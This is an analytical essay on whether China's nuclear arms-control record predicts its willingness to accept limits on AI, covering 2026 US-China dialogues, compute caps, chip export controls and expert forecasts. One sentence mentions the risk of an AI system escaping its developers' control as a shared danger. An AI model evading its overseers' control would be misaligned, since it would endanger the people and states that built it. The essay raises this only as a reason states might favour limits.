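# China's incentives to accept limits on AI, compared with its record on nuclear arms control

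## The question and the background it needs

China is one of the five states that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and Chinese and American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. China's government refuses to negotiate over the size of its nuclear forces, arguing mainly that they are far smaller than the American and Russian ones. But it has called for global rules on AI since 2023, and in September 2026 it agreed to a dialogue on AI with Washington.

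New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. That day the Chinese Foreign Ministry said, in the English wording of CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Russia/USA/Nuclear Treaty* (2026), that China "will not join the nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage". According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), President Donald Trump did not take up a Russian proposal to respect the treaty's central limits for one more year, and instead sought talks that would include both China and Russia.

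In late September Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The White House then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Three weeks later, according to 孟 (2026) in *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应*, a reporter again asked the Foreign Ministry about nuclear talks. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that China's forces were not on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia, and that asking China to join disarmament negotiations at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible.

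The contrast narrowed a little on 19 November, when Xi hosted Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. The three announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set out no steps toward limits on their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), although Xi's own statement that day left out China's usual condition that Washington and Moscow make deep cuts first. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points, on the United Nations, petroleum, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk, and does not mention AI. By December 2026 China had agreed to talk with Washington about the dangers of both AI and nuclear weapons, but had not agreed with Washington on a cap in either field.

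### Two kinds of arms control

Arms control covers agreements by which states restrict the development, number, deployment or use of weapons, or lower the risk of their use. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* uses a narrower definition, limited to control over the weapons themselves, which can apply at any stage of a weapon's life. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to keep a technology from spreading. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions prohibit the weapons but not the underlying technology. New START allowed nuclear weapons but limited their number, and other agreements regulate only how armies may use a weapon in war. An agreement also need not be a treaty. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has had little effect on whether restraint lasts, and that fear of the other side responding in kind to a violation has mattered far more.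 An informal understanding between Washington and Beijing could therefore have some effect.

Wu Riqiang, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, offers a division that suits the Chinese case better. *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu 2025) separates agreements that limit capabilities from agreements that build confidence and reduce risk. A capability limit caps or cuts what a state may have or build, such as the number of warheads or the computing power for training AI. A risk-reduction measure, such as a hotline or a promise to notify the other side of missile launches, lowers the chance of accident or misreading without limiting capabilities.

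The United States and the Soviet Union eventually used both. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and later added launch notifications and a risk-reduction centre in each capital, because each feared an imminent attack by the other and might strike first as a result. They agreed to cap their missiles in 1972, by which time the Soviet Union had largely caught up. The last treaty in the series that began then, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

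A cap requires a government to give up something that it has or could build, and usually to let a rival check that it has done so. Risk reduction measures such as a hotline require much less, and a state with few weapons has as much reason as a state with many to fear a war that starts by mistake. China's stated reason for refusing nuclear talks, the small size of its arsenal, therefore explains its refusal to discuss caps better than its refusal to discuss risk reduction. Wu reports that specialists widely regard a cap on Chinese forces as unrealistic for now, because China is still so far behind, but that its reluctance to discuss even risk reduction has puzzled many of them. Wu's own explanation is that Beijing puts building up its forces, and keeping them secret, ahead of reassuring its rivals. Risk reduction can require giving up some secrecy, since a state that announces its launches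 reveals something about its missiles to its rival.

Under this distinction, the dialogue and incident channel in the September agreement on AI are risk-reduction measures, and thin ones so far. Berkowitz noted that neither government had made clear which incidents would call for using the channel or what each would tell the other. In November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that the two countries would go on competing in AI while working together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. China accepted nothing in September that would slow its own development of AI, so the agreement is weak evidence about how it would respond to a proposal that would.

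### What a limit on AI would cover

The AI systems that matter most for this question are large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and software agents. A developer makes one by running huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and changing those numbers until the output improves. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. A model at the frontier two years ago would be well behind it today.

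Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and it comes from advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of these chips for weeks or months, and serving it to millions of users takes many more. The American firm Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, can make. Because the supply chain depends on so few firms, Washington has been able since October 2022 to restrict China's access to the best chips and to the equipment for making them.

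Compute is also what a limit on AI capabilities would most likely restrict, because chips are physical goods that sit in large buildings and draw a lot of electricity, whereas data and training methods are easy to copy and hard to count. Lamberth and Scharre, who write mainly about military uses of AI, include restrictions on computing hardware among the ways states might verify that the other side is keeping an agreement. A government could in principle accept a ceiling on the compute that goes into any one model, much as the parties to New START accepted a ceiling on warheads.

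Most leading American companies keep the weights (the trained parameters) of their best models on their own servers and sell access. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the developer publishes the weights. Nobody can recall these models after publication, which complicates any agreement that depends on knowing who has which models.

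The United States and China matter most to an agreement on frontier AI because their companies build nearly all models at or near the frontier. Firms elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, build capable models with far fewer resources. An agreement between the two countries would cover most of what it was meant to control, at least until others caught up, but would miss a large part if either country stayed out. Lamberth and Scharre count the number of necessary parties among the main conditions for successful arms control, and observe that the Cold War made agreement easier because only two superpowers had to agree. By that measure, a deal on frontier AI has one advantage over a nuclear deal that includes China, because the nuclear deal would need Russia too.

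### Parity and near-peers

Much of the argument about China depends on how far behind it is. Parity is rough equality between rivals in a given capability, and a near-peer is close enough behind the leader that catching up is a realistic aim. China has not reached parity or near-peer status in nuclear weapons, though it is getting closer. Wu gives estimates of around 260 Chinese warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025, but still judges that China's capabilities fall far short of the American and Russian ones. In AI, China is close enough to the United States that most observers treat it as a near-peer.

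The words "in the capability at issue" matter because a country can rank differently in different parts of the same field. China could be a near-peer in model quality but much further behind in the chips its models run on, so its position under a limit on models would differ from its position under a limit on compute.

### What counts as an incentive

An incentive here is what a government expects to gain or lose by accepting a limit. Its public statements may not reflect its incentives, since it can praise global rules that it expects never to bind it, or denounce a limit that it would accept in return for the right concessions. Those statements are still evidence, because a position becomes harder to abandon when officials repeat it for years, but they are weaker evidence than what the government has signed, built or given up.

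The events of November 2026 show how hard the two can be to separate. Xi left out the demand that Washington and Moscow cut first, which may have been a change of policy or a courtesy to his guests on the day of a summit. That morning, according to the Arms Control Association, Trump told Fox News that when he said he wanted China to stop building, the Chinese asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. If his account is accurate, Beijing had a condition, whereas Mao had called the idea "impossible" a month before. But the account is a second-hand version of a private conversation, from a leader with his own reasons to present a deal as near, and he himself called the condition "a hard thing".

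China's incentives are also hard to infer from its AI diplomacy. Beijing gives up little by calling for global governance as long as nobody proposes a rule that would cap Chinese training runs or bring foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. To infer an incentive from these calls, one would need to know what China would lose under the rules it has in mind, and whether it would still want them despite that loss.

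### The question

The question is how well China's conduct on nuclear arms control predicts whether it would accept limits on AI, and which kinds. A simple reading of the nuclear record suggests that China would join talks late, accept few limits and refuse any cap until it had caught up. Three differences between the cases could make that prediction wrong.

China's position on AI differs from its position on nuclear arms in three ways. First, China is a distant third in warheads but a close second in AI. It refuses nuclear limits on the ground that the gap is too wide for equal obligations to be fair, and that argument applies less obviously to AI. Second, Washington already uses export controls to restrict the compute available to China without its consent. Beijing would have to judge any American offer of a limit against that background, and might see it as a chance to bargain for relief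 or as another attempt to hold China down. Third, China has mostly responded to others' proposals on nuclear arms, but has put forward its own on AI.

These differences in China's position are one reason the nuclear record could mislead. Beijing might reason about AI exactly as it reasons about missiles, asking how a limit would affect its security and its chances of catching up, and reach a different answer because its position is different.

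China's nuclear record could also mislead because AI is a different technology, whatever China's rank. Lamberth and Scharre give three reasons why AI is hard to control: it has countless civilian uses, it is still changing quickly, and compliance is hard to check. To illustrate the second, they cite the agreements against poison gas before the First World War, which covered only gas released from projectiles. Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, used canisters and so complied with the letter of the rule. A limit on AI training written today could likewise fail to cover the next method.

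Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on another problem with checking compliance. The openness that assures one state of another's compliance may also reveal weaknesses that the first could exploit. Inspectors who count missile silos learn where the silos are, and inspectors in a data centre might learn how a company trains its models, which has commercial and military value. A government trying to catch up under export controls may also be especially unwilling to show where its chips came from.

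Some features of AI may make agreement easier. A warhead mainly endangers the country it is aimed at, but an AI system that could escape its developers' control, or give a small group the means to cause a disaster, would also endanger the country that built it. A leader who believed this would have a reason to want limits that has little to do with who is ahead. The two explanations therefore lead to different expectations. If China's willingness to accept limits depends mainly on its position, that willingness should change as the gap closes or widens and as Washington tightens or loosens its controls. If it depends more on the technology, the same obstacles and fears should appear in Washington, and a change in China's rank should affect its willingness much less.

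## Why China has refused nuclear limits, and which limits it accepted

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Its government has called for the abolition of nuclear weapons ever since, while refusing nearly every proposal to limit its own. Wu (2025) gives the main scholarly explanation in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, an article in *International Security*. Wu argues that China, as the weaker party in an unequal nuclear relationship, developed its own tradition, in which arms control policy serves mainly to protect the modernisation of its forces. Many scholars, in Wu's view, mistakenly treat the theory of arms control that grew out of American and Soviet experience as universal.

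That tradition contains several reasons for refusing limits. Some of them would lose their force if China caught up, and others would not.

### The reasons for refusing

Wu begins with the nuclear threats China faced from the United States, during the Korean War and two crises over Taiwan in the 1950s, and from the Soviet Union, during the border conflict of 1969. Chinese leaders decided in January 1955 to build a bomb. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to bring China into the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Those three countries already had working weapons and could go on testing underground, while China had not yet tested a bomb. Wu describes the invitation as an attempt to stop China's programme. China stayed out of the treaty and tested its first device in 1964.

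Later American and Soviet proposals to restrict testing strengthened a suspicion in Beijing that the superpowers would write rules for everyone else once they had tested enough themselves. By 1996, when the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45. Designers use test explosions to learn whether a warhead works and how to make a smaller one, so a halt leaves each country with roughly the knowledge it already has. According to Wu, the treaty kept China's programme at a low technical level, particularly in warhead reliability and new designs. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, the Chinese cabinet's press office, presents the small number of tests as proof that China never wanted an arms race.

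Chinese officials most often justify refusing limits by pointing to the small size of their arsenal. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts it at about 620 warheads. The United States and Russia together hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads, or roughly 4,000 each. Beijing argues that, in fairness, the countries with the most weapons should cut first. It is also concerned about deterrence, which requires that enough of its weapons survive a nuclear attack to hit back, known as a retaliatory capability. If all three countries halved their arsenals, Washington and Moscow would still have about 2,000 warheads each and Beijing about 310. An attacker might hope to destroy most of the 310 and shoot down the rest. Wu reports that Chinese strategists still worry about this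 because the United States is improving both its ability to hit Chinese launchers and its missile defences.

China's small arsenal does not rule out every limit, however. Its whole stockpile is well under half of New START's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, who estimate the world's arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, think that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, so few would count as deployed. Even the Pentagon's highest past projection, about 1,500 warheads by 2035, would fit under that ceiling. China could accept such a limit without dismantling any weapons, so its refusal to negotiate must rest on something besides the size of its arsenal.

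Secrecy is a more likely obstacle. A country with 4,000 warheads can let inspectors count them and still expect many to survive an attack. A country with a few hundred may depend on its enemy not knowing how many it has, where they are and which launchers are empty. Verification would reveal those facts, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman identified. The exposure cost of an agreement is the harm a government expects from such disclosure.

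Chinese practice fits this reasoning. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Beijing has never published the size of its arsenal and has barely acknowledged its three new fields of missile silos. The Pentagon says it has also not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017. In the white paper, the government argues that each country should decide for itself how much to reveal and that openness about intentions matters most at present. It describes its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical form of transparency, although rivals cannot verify intentions by inspection. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, warned that the white paper might disappoint readers who wanted more detail about the arsenal, but added that such detail was never likely.

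Secrecy also protects China less than it once did, because commercial satellite images have revealed its silo fields, which contain 320 silos by Wu's count. Outsiders still cannot tell with confidence how many silos hold missiles or how many warheads each missile will carry. New START inspectors checked such facts at American and Russian bases.

Wu sees behind these objections a general belief that the superpowers use arms control to restrain China. The belief runs through the white paper, which criticises "a certain country", plainly the United States, for withdrawing from the treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles and for building the Golden Dome, a global missile defence system. The white paper also accuses a handful of countries of using nonproliferation as a pretext to cut developing countries off from technology. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of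 Technology Sydney, traces the paper's stance to the tradition that Wu describes. This belief is hard to change because a campaign to push China into talks looks like further evidence for it. Wu makes this point about the first Trump administration, which tried and failed to shame China into negotiating in 2020.

### The conditions for joining

China has usually refused nuclear limits by setting conditions. In 1982, at a special session of the UN General Assembly, it presented its first concrete package of nuclear disarmament proposals. According to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a book from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, China said that if the United States and the Soviet Union each halved their arsenals and permanently stopped testing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons, it would be willing to do the same. Washington and Moscow have since cut far more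 than half of their 1982 arsenals. But both are still modernising their forces, so Beijing can say that they have met only part of the condition.

By November 2025 China's condition no longer included a number. In the white paper the government asks the countries with the largest arsenals to keep making "drastic and substantive" cuts that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. All nuclear-weapon states should then join multilateral negotiations "when conditions are ripe". Beijing can decide for itself when that is, whereas anyone could have checked whether the superpowers had halved their arsenals. The newer wording also assumes that Britain and France will take part in the negotiations. But the 1982 offer probably carried little risk for China, since neither superpower was likely to accept it at the time, so the change of wording may be weaker evidence of a change in Beijing's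 willingness than it seems.

The first direct American request came in April 2019. Trump raised the idea of three-way arms control with Liu He, a Chinese vice-premier visiting the White House for trade talks, as Wu recounts in the Chinese journal *Foreign Affairs Review*. Wu (2019), in *Trilateral arms control initiative*, adds that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told the Senate that month that the administration wanted China inside New START. For a time, Washington made extending the treaty conditional on Chinese participation. Beijing refused because of the disparity in arsenals and told the United States and Russia to keep cutting theirs to create the conditions for others to join.

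The *Foreign Affairs Review* article concludes that, as China's military power grows, it will be hard for the country to avoid some form of participation in arms control in the near future, and that China should study how the Americans and Soviets negotiated. The journal belongs to a university under the Foreign Ministry, so the idea was evidently acceptable to discuss.

In November 2023 American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control. China declined to follow up and gave American arms transfers to Taiwan as its reason, according to the Arms Control Association. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* lists among China's standing positions that governments should not separate nuclear issues from the wider relationship. Beijing can thus use its participation in talks as leverage over Taiwan, and it would still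 have that motive with a larger arsenal. A better relationship might help. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) disputes the claim that China is "just not interested" and finds some progress during the Obama years, although the two countries' different approaches to arms control prevented a breakthrough.

China's position did not change for months after New START expired in February 2026. On 16 October, Mao Ning called Chinese participation impossible. The same day, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a General Assembly committee that "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal" must make drastic reductions, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). Li did not name the country, but he quoted an American description of the American deterrent. Both officials therefore put the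 duty to cut on the United States, although Russia's arsenal is about as large.

The tone changed in November. A week before the Shenzhen summit, the American side announced that China had agreed on the importance of leader-level talks to advance denuclearisation, according to CNA's *US says China agreed importance of leader-level talks to advance denuclearisation* (2026). In the summit declaration, the three leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed this statement in 1985, and China had already adopted it with the other four recognised nuclear powers in January 2022, so repeating it committed China to nothing new. In AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said the meeting could at best start a process leading to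 sustained talks.

According to Trump, China's condition is that the United States cut 2,000 weapons, about half of its usable stockpile. China asked for a similar proportion in 1982, so if Trump's account is right, Beijing has gone back to a condition that others can check. After the summit, however, Trump cast doubt on whether the United States would cut its arsenal at all (Abdalla, 2026, *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision*).

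### What China has accepted

China has also sometimes dropped long-held positions on arms control. From 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, all of which it had "lambasted for years", according to Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*.

Of these cases, the test ban is the hardest to reconcile with the view that China accepts only limits that require no sacrifice. By Wu's own account, the treaty preserved a large American advantage. China signed it anyway, though only after finishing its own series of tests in July 1996, two months earlier. The treaty has never entered into force, and in the white paper the government still refers to domestic preparations for implementing it. Meanwhile, China has joined the monitoring system. Since December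 2016 the treaty organisation has certified five radionuclide and seismic stations in China, and in 2025 it certified an infrasound station at Kunming.

American officials dispute China's compliance with the test ban. Kristensen and colleagues report that in February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test with an explosive yield on 22 June 2020 and of preparing larger ones. China's ambassador called the charge groundless. The Arms Control Association reports that Chinese and American officials have since met quietly to discuss it. If the accusation is true, the ban has constrained China less than Wu's account implies.

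The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that China can accept intrusive verification. It bans a whole class of weapons and lets international inspectors into private chemical plants as well as military sites. By the end of 2024 China had received 701 on-site inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial facilities, which the government says is more than any other party. The total partly reflects the size of China's chemical industry, which has the most declared facilities, but foreign inspectors have still been entering Chinese commercial premises for decades.

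Chemical weapons inspections were easier for China to accept than inspections of nuclear forces for two reasons. The convention allows no party any chemical weapons, so it leaves China no weaker than the United States. And a visit to a chemical plant may expose a company's trade secrets but does not reveal military targets to an enemy. China also says it wants a legally binding verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none.

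China's record on nuclear risk reduction depends heavily on the partner. China and Russia have a formal agreement to notify each other of launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. Russia and the United States each have several times as many warheads as China, so having fewer warheads cannot by itself explain why China has such an agreement with Russia but not with the United States. In September 2024 China did notify the United States, France and some other countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, but the notice was voluntary and China can omit it next time. According to Kristensen and colleagues, it did not notify Japan or the Philippines, which are much closer.

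China's own proposals mostly ask more of others than of itself. In 1994 it sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty on mutual no first use, and in July 2024 it asked them again for a treaty or a political statement. Russia agreed to a mutual pledge with China in 1994, and China and the United States declared in 1998 that they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other. A no-first-use treaty would oblige Washington to give up an option it has always kept, while China would be repeating a promise it made in 1964. Inspectors could not verify either side's compliance. The treaty would reduce danger if everyone believed it, but China's support for it is weak evidence of whether China would accept a cap.

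China supports a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, but its support is weaker evidence that it would accept limits because the ban is not close. Kristensen and colleagues cite estimates that China's existing stocks could support roughly 1,000 warheads. A much larger arsenal would need new material, so a ban agreed soon would constrain China's buildup. But Beijing insists that all the key countries take part and that only the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva may negotiate the treaty. The conference works by consensus and has completed no treaty since the test ban. According to a Hoover Institution study, China has accepted some nuclear restraints but remains reluctant to negotiate limits or reductions.

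### Which reasons depend on being weaker

China's argument about the size of its arsenal depends most directly on its weakness. At parity, China could no longer credibly say that its forces were on a different scale from the others', and its demand that the others cut first would lose most of its appeal abroad.

The case for secrecy depends on how vulnerable the force is, and even a smaller force can be secure if an enemy cannot find it. Wu notes reports that China's six Type 094 missile submarines have begun continuous patrols at sea. More and quieter submarines could make it safe for China to reveal its number of warheads long before that number approached the American one. China would still have to change its habit of secrecy, and Kristensen and colleagues expect that building a culture of nuclear transparency from nothing will take time.

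Unless China resumed testing, it would still have data from 45 nuclear explosions, compared with 1,050 for the United States, even if it built as many warheads.

China's belief that arms control is a tool of stronger states arose when China was weak, but it no longer depends on that weakness. Wu does not expect the belief to fade just because China's arsenal grows. He argues that Beijing must revise its beliefs through "nuclear learning" from the Cold War and the war in Ukraine. Much of this learning has happened in unofficial and semi-official meetings, which since the mid-1980s have trained Chinese scholars and let missile force officers observe international discussions. The Pentagon stopped funding the semi-official meetings in 2019 because official talks had made no progress. China's linking of arms control to Taiwan also does not depend on the balance of forces, and a stronger China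 might press the link harder.

### Wu's explanation and Zhao's

Tong Zhao, another leading specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, gives politics a larger role. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises an essay in which Zhao attributes the buildup largely to a belief that perceived Chinese weakness was encouraging the United States to be more assertive. In his view, the broader aim was to undermine Washington's confidence in its overall dominance. Zhao also thinks China's approach to nuclear weapons is less philosophically distinctive than observers once supposed.

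Domestic politics lends this reading some support. Leveringhaus (2025) writes in the *Texas National Security Review* that under Xi the Communist Party has raised the national, social and political value of nuclear weapons to an unprecedented level. That may make it harder for the leadership to bargain the weapons away, whatever its generals think about the arsenal's ability to survive an attack.

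Wu and Zhao agree that Beijing does not want a limit now, but they differ over what might change its mind. In Wu's account, Beijing needs confidence that its forces would survive a first strike. Washington could help by restraining its own programmes and accepting that each country is vulnerable to the other. If Zhao is right, a secure retaliatory force might not be enough, because Beijing also wants the weapons to change how Washington sees China. A formal limit that left China visibly inferior would work against that purpose, and Beijing might take American restraint as a sign that the buildup was succeeding.

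The public evidence does not settle which account is right. China showed off several new nuclear systems at its 2025 military parade while keeping its numbers secret, which fits a government that wants to impress Washington. But a government anxious about a first strike would behave in much the same way, and would also build hundreds of silos, because an attacker would have to hit each one. The two accounts also overlap, since a government that has faced nuclear threats could easily conclude that weakness invites pressure. Zhao's remark that many senior officials and experts know little about China's nuclear strategy is a reason for caution about official explanations. A spokeswoman who cites the size of the arsenal may be repeating the approved line without knowing the leadership's motives.

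### A larger arsenal and the same refusal

China's buildup is a rough test of the argument from weakness. Its stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to about 620 in 2026. SIPRI and Kristensen and colleagues both give the 2026 figure, but their estimates are not independent, since Hans Kristensen works on both. China did not become more willing to negotiate while its arsenal more than doubled, as it should have if weakness were the whole explanation. It refused three-way talks in 2019 and 2020, dropped the consultation begun in 2023, and refused again in February and October 2026. It moved only on risk reduction, with the 2023 meeting, the 2024 launch notice and the dialogue announced in Shenzhen.

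One objection is that the gap is still too large for the test to count. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that the expansion will produce parity, and note that 1,500 warheads in 2035 would be less than half of today's American stockpile. The forecasts also deserve some doubt. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon still put the number at only a little over 200. The Pentagon has also reported that production slowed in 2024.

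This reply is convincing as a defence of China's refusal to cut its arsenal. It does less to explain why China refuses to discuss a ceiling well above its present numbers, or why it has long been reluctant to accept measures that would not affect those numbers at all. Wu can answer that China's main concern is confidence in survival, and that American programmes such as the Golden Dome, which SIPRI reports may cost $1.2 trillion, have kept that confidence low while the arsenal grew. He may well be right, but this makes his account difficult to test, because the level at which China would feel secure depends on Beijing's own judgement and changes whenever Washington builds something new.

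Launchers may be a clearer test of the weakness explanation than warheads. By January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into its three northern silo fields. SIPRI thinks that by about 2030 China could have at least as many intercontinental ballistic missiles as either the United States or Russia. Chinese officials could then still say that China had far fewer warheads, but not that its long-range missile force was much smaller. If Beijing still had no launch notification agreement with Washington by then, weakness would be a much poorer explanation for the lack of one than it is now.

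## Four predictions about China and AI limits

Most forecasts of how China would respond to a limit on AI start from the fact that China is behind, which is also the reason its officials give for refusing nuclear talks. Forecasters disagree about what a government in that position wants. Some expect Beijing to reject any cap until it has caught up, and others expect it to welcome negotiations as a way to slow the United States down. A more hopeful group, including several Chinese scholars, thinks that dangers shared by both countries will make narrow agreements possible whoever is ahead. Some researchers doubt that nuclear history is much of a guide to AI, because the technologies are so different.

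These views overlap. Several of the people who most doubt China's motives still want Washington to talk to Beijing, and they differ mainly over what the talks could produce.

### Catching up before accepting limits

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and now a fellow at GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, wrote about the coming talks in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to the United States. Some proposals rely mainly on a deal with China to contain the dangers of frontier AI. One of them, Plan A, proposes agreements to declare compute and to pause AI training by 2029, and uses arms control as a precedent. But Kimmel thinks China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind, and "that is the stronger parallel to the AI race".

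If the two countries agreed on a limit today, China would do so while trailing the United States, and would have to show its programme to a rival that already restricts its supply of chips. Kimmel says Beijing may suspect that the real aim of a proposed limit is to hold China back, and that it is reluctant to accept the openness and self-restraint on which earlier arms control agreements depended. Kimmel therefore expects China to keep competing at the frontier and thinks a treaty is unlikely in the near term. The two governments could still succeed in exchanging information about dangers they both fear.

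Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser under President Joe Biden, describes the same suspicion. In the Los Angeles Times report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he said that the Chinese naturally regard any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". Sullivan's judgement of Xi and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, draws on private exchanges with them, so he is better informed than most, but he is explaining the other side's motives after talks that disappointed his own side. Although he thinks Beijing distrusts limits on what it can build, he believes that Xi and Wang accepted the need for some cooperation. In his view, they felt less urgency than the Americans did, but their urgency has since grown. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (January 2026), he urged the two countries to engage each other on the dangers.

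Some Chinese strategists also take a different lesson from the Cold War. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, recalls remarking at a meeting in Beijing that the Americans and Soviets had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark by an unnamed person is thin evidence, but the reasoning is easy to follow. Americans tend to remember arms control as making both sides safer, while a Chinese strategist may remember that the Soviet Union later collapsed.

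A still older episode may be closer to China's position in AI, because it involves a country that had not yet caught up. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Countries would have handed nuclear technology to an international body that controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. They also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

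Tong Zhao's account of China's nuclear buildup suggests a similar prediction. If Beijing believes that visible weakness invites American pressure, it has a reason to avoid any AI agreement that would put its inferiority in writing. Zhao (2020), in *View From Beijing*, also argued that effective nuclear arms control with China would probably require confidence-building measures (steps that reassure a rival) from the United States. Zhao was writing about nuclear weapons, but a government that wants reassurance before it discusses missiles would probably also want it before discussing AI, particularly while Washington is tightening its chip export controls.

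It is less clear what "catching up" would mean. Kimmel's phrase about a race for nuclear parity goes further than the leading outside estimates of China's arsenal. A country that wants only a secure retaliatory capability can stop building well short of its rival's numbers. AI has no obvious stopping point, because companies and armies can always use a better model. A Chinese government that insisted on catching up first might therefore refuse limits on AI for longer than limits on warheads. But the gap in AI is much smaller, so Beijing might close it sooner.

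### Negotiating for advantage

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire agrees that China will not now accept a limit on its ability to close the gap. McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council and had earlier been the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He was writing in May 2026, before the Beijing summit at which Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue. McGuire thinks Beijing had long wanted such a dialogue mainly to gain access to technology. He thinks China's leaders fear falling further behind more than they fear what a terrorist might do with a dangerous model. He would expect them to break any meaningful limit they signed, and he believes nobody could verify whether they had.

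McGuire argues that Beijing would treat any limit on its AI capabilities as a form of arms control. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Beall heard much the same lesson in Beijing. McGuire adds that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance before that crisis and reached their first real agreements within a year of it. But according to Wu, China's leaders responded to American nuclear threats in the 1950s by deciding to build a bomb, so a crisis does not always make a government more willing to accept limits.

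According to McGuire, no effective agreement is possible while China believes that it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. Washington could loosen its chip controls and hope for good faith, wait for a disaster to change minds in Beijing, or, as he prefers, tighten the controls and widen its lead. He thinks that if the American lead grew from the eight months he estimates to eighteen or twenty-four, China would be frightened enough to welcome talks that put even modest limits on American models, and more likely to comply with any resulting agreement. The nuclear record supports only half of this prediction, because being far behind in warheads has made China keen for its rivals to cut theirs but not willing to accept a cap of its own.

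A more modest charge is that Beijing uses the talks to collect information. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, made this charge in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), but she also argued that the subject was too important and dangerous for Washington to avoid. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he thought talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property, but another Democratic senator and a Republican were open to them. Former American officials cited by Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* thought the talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

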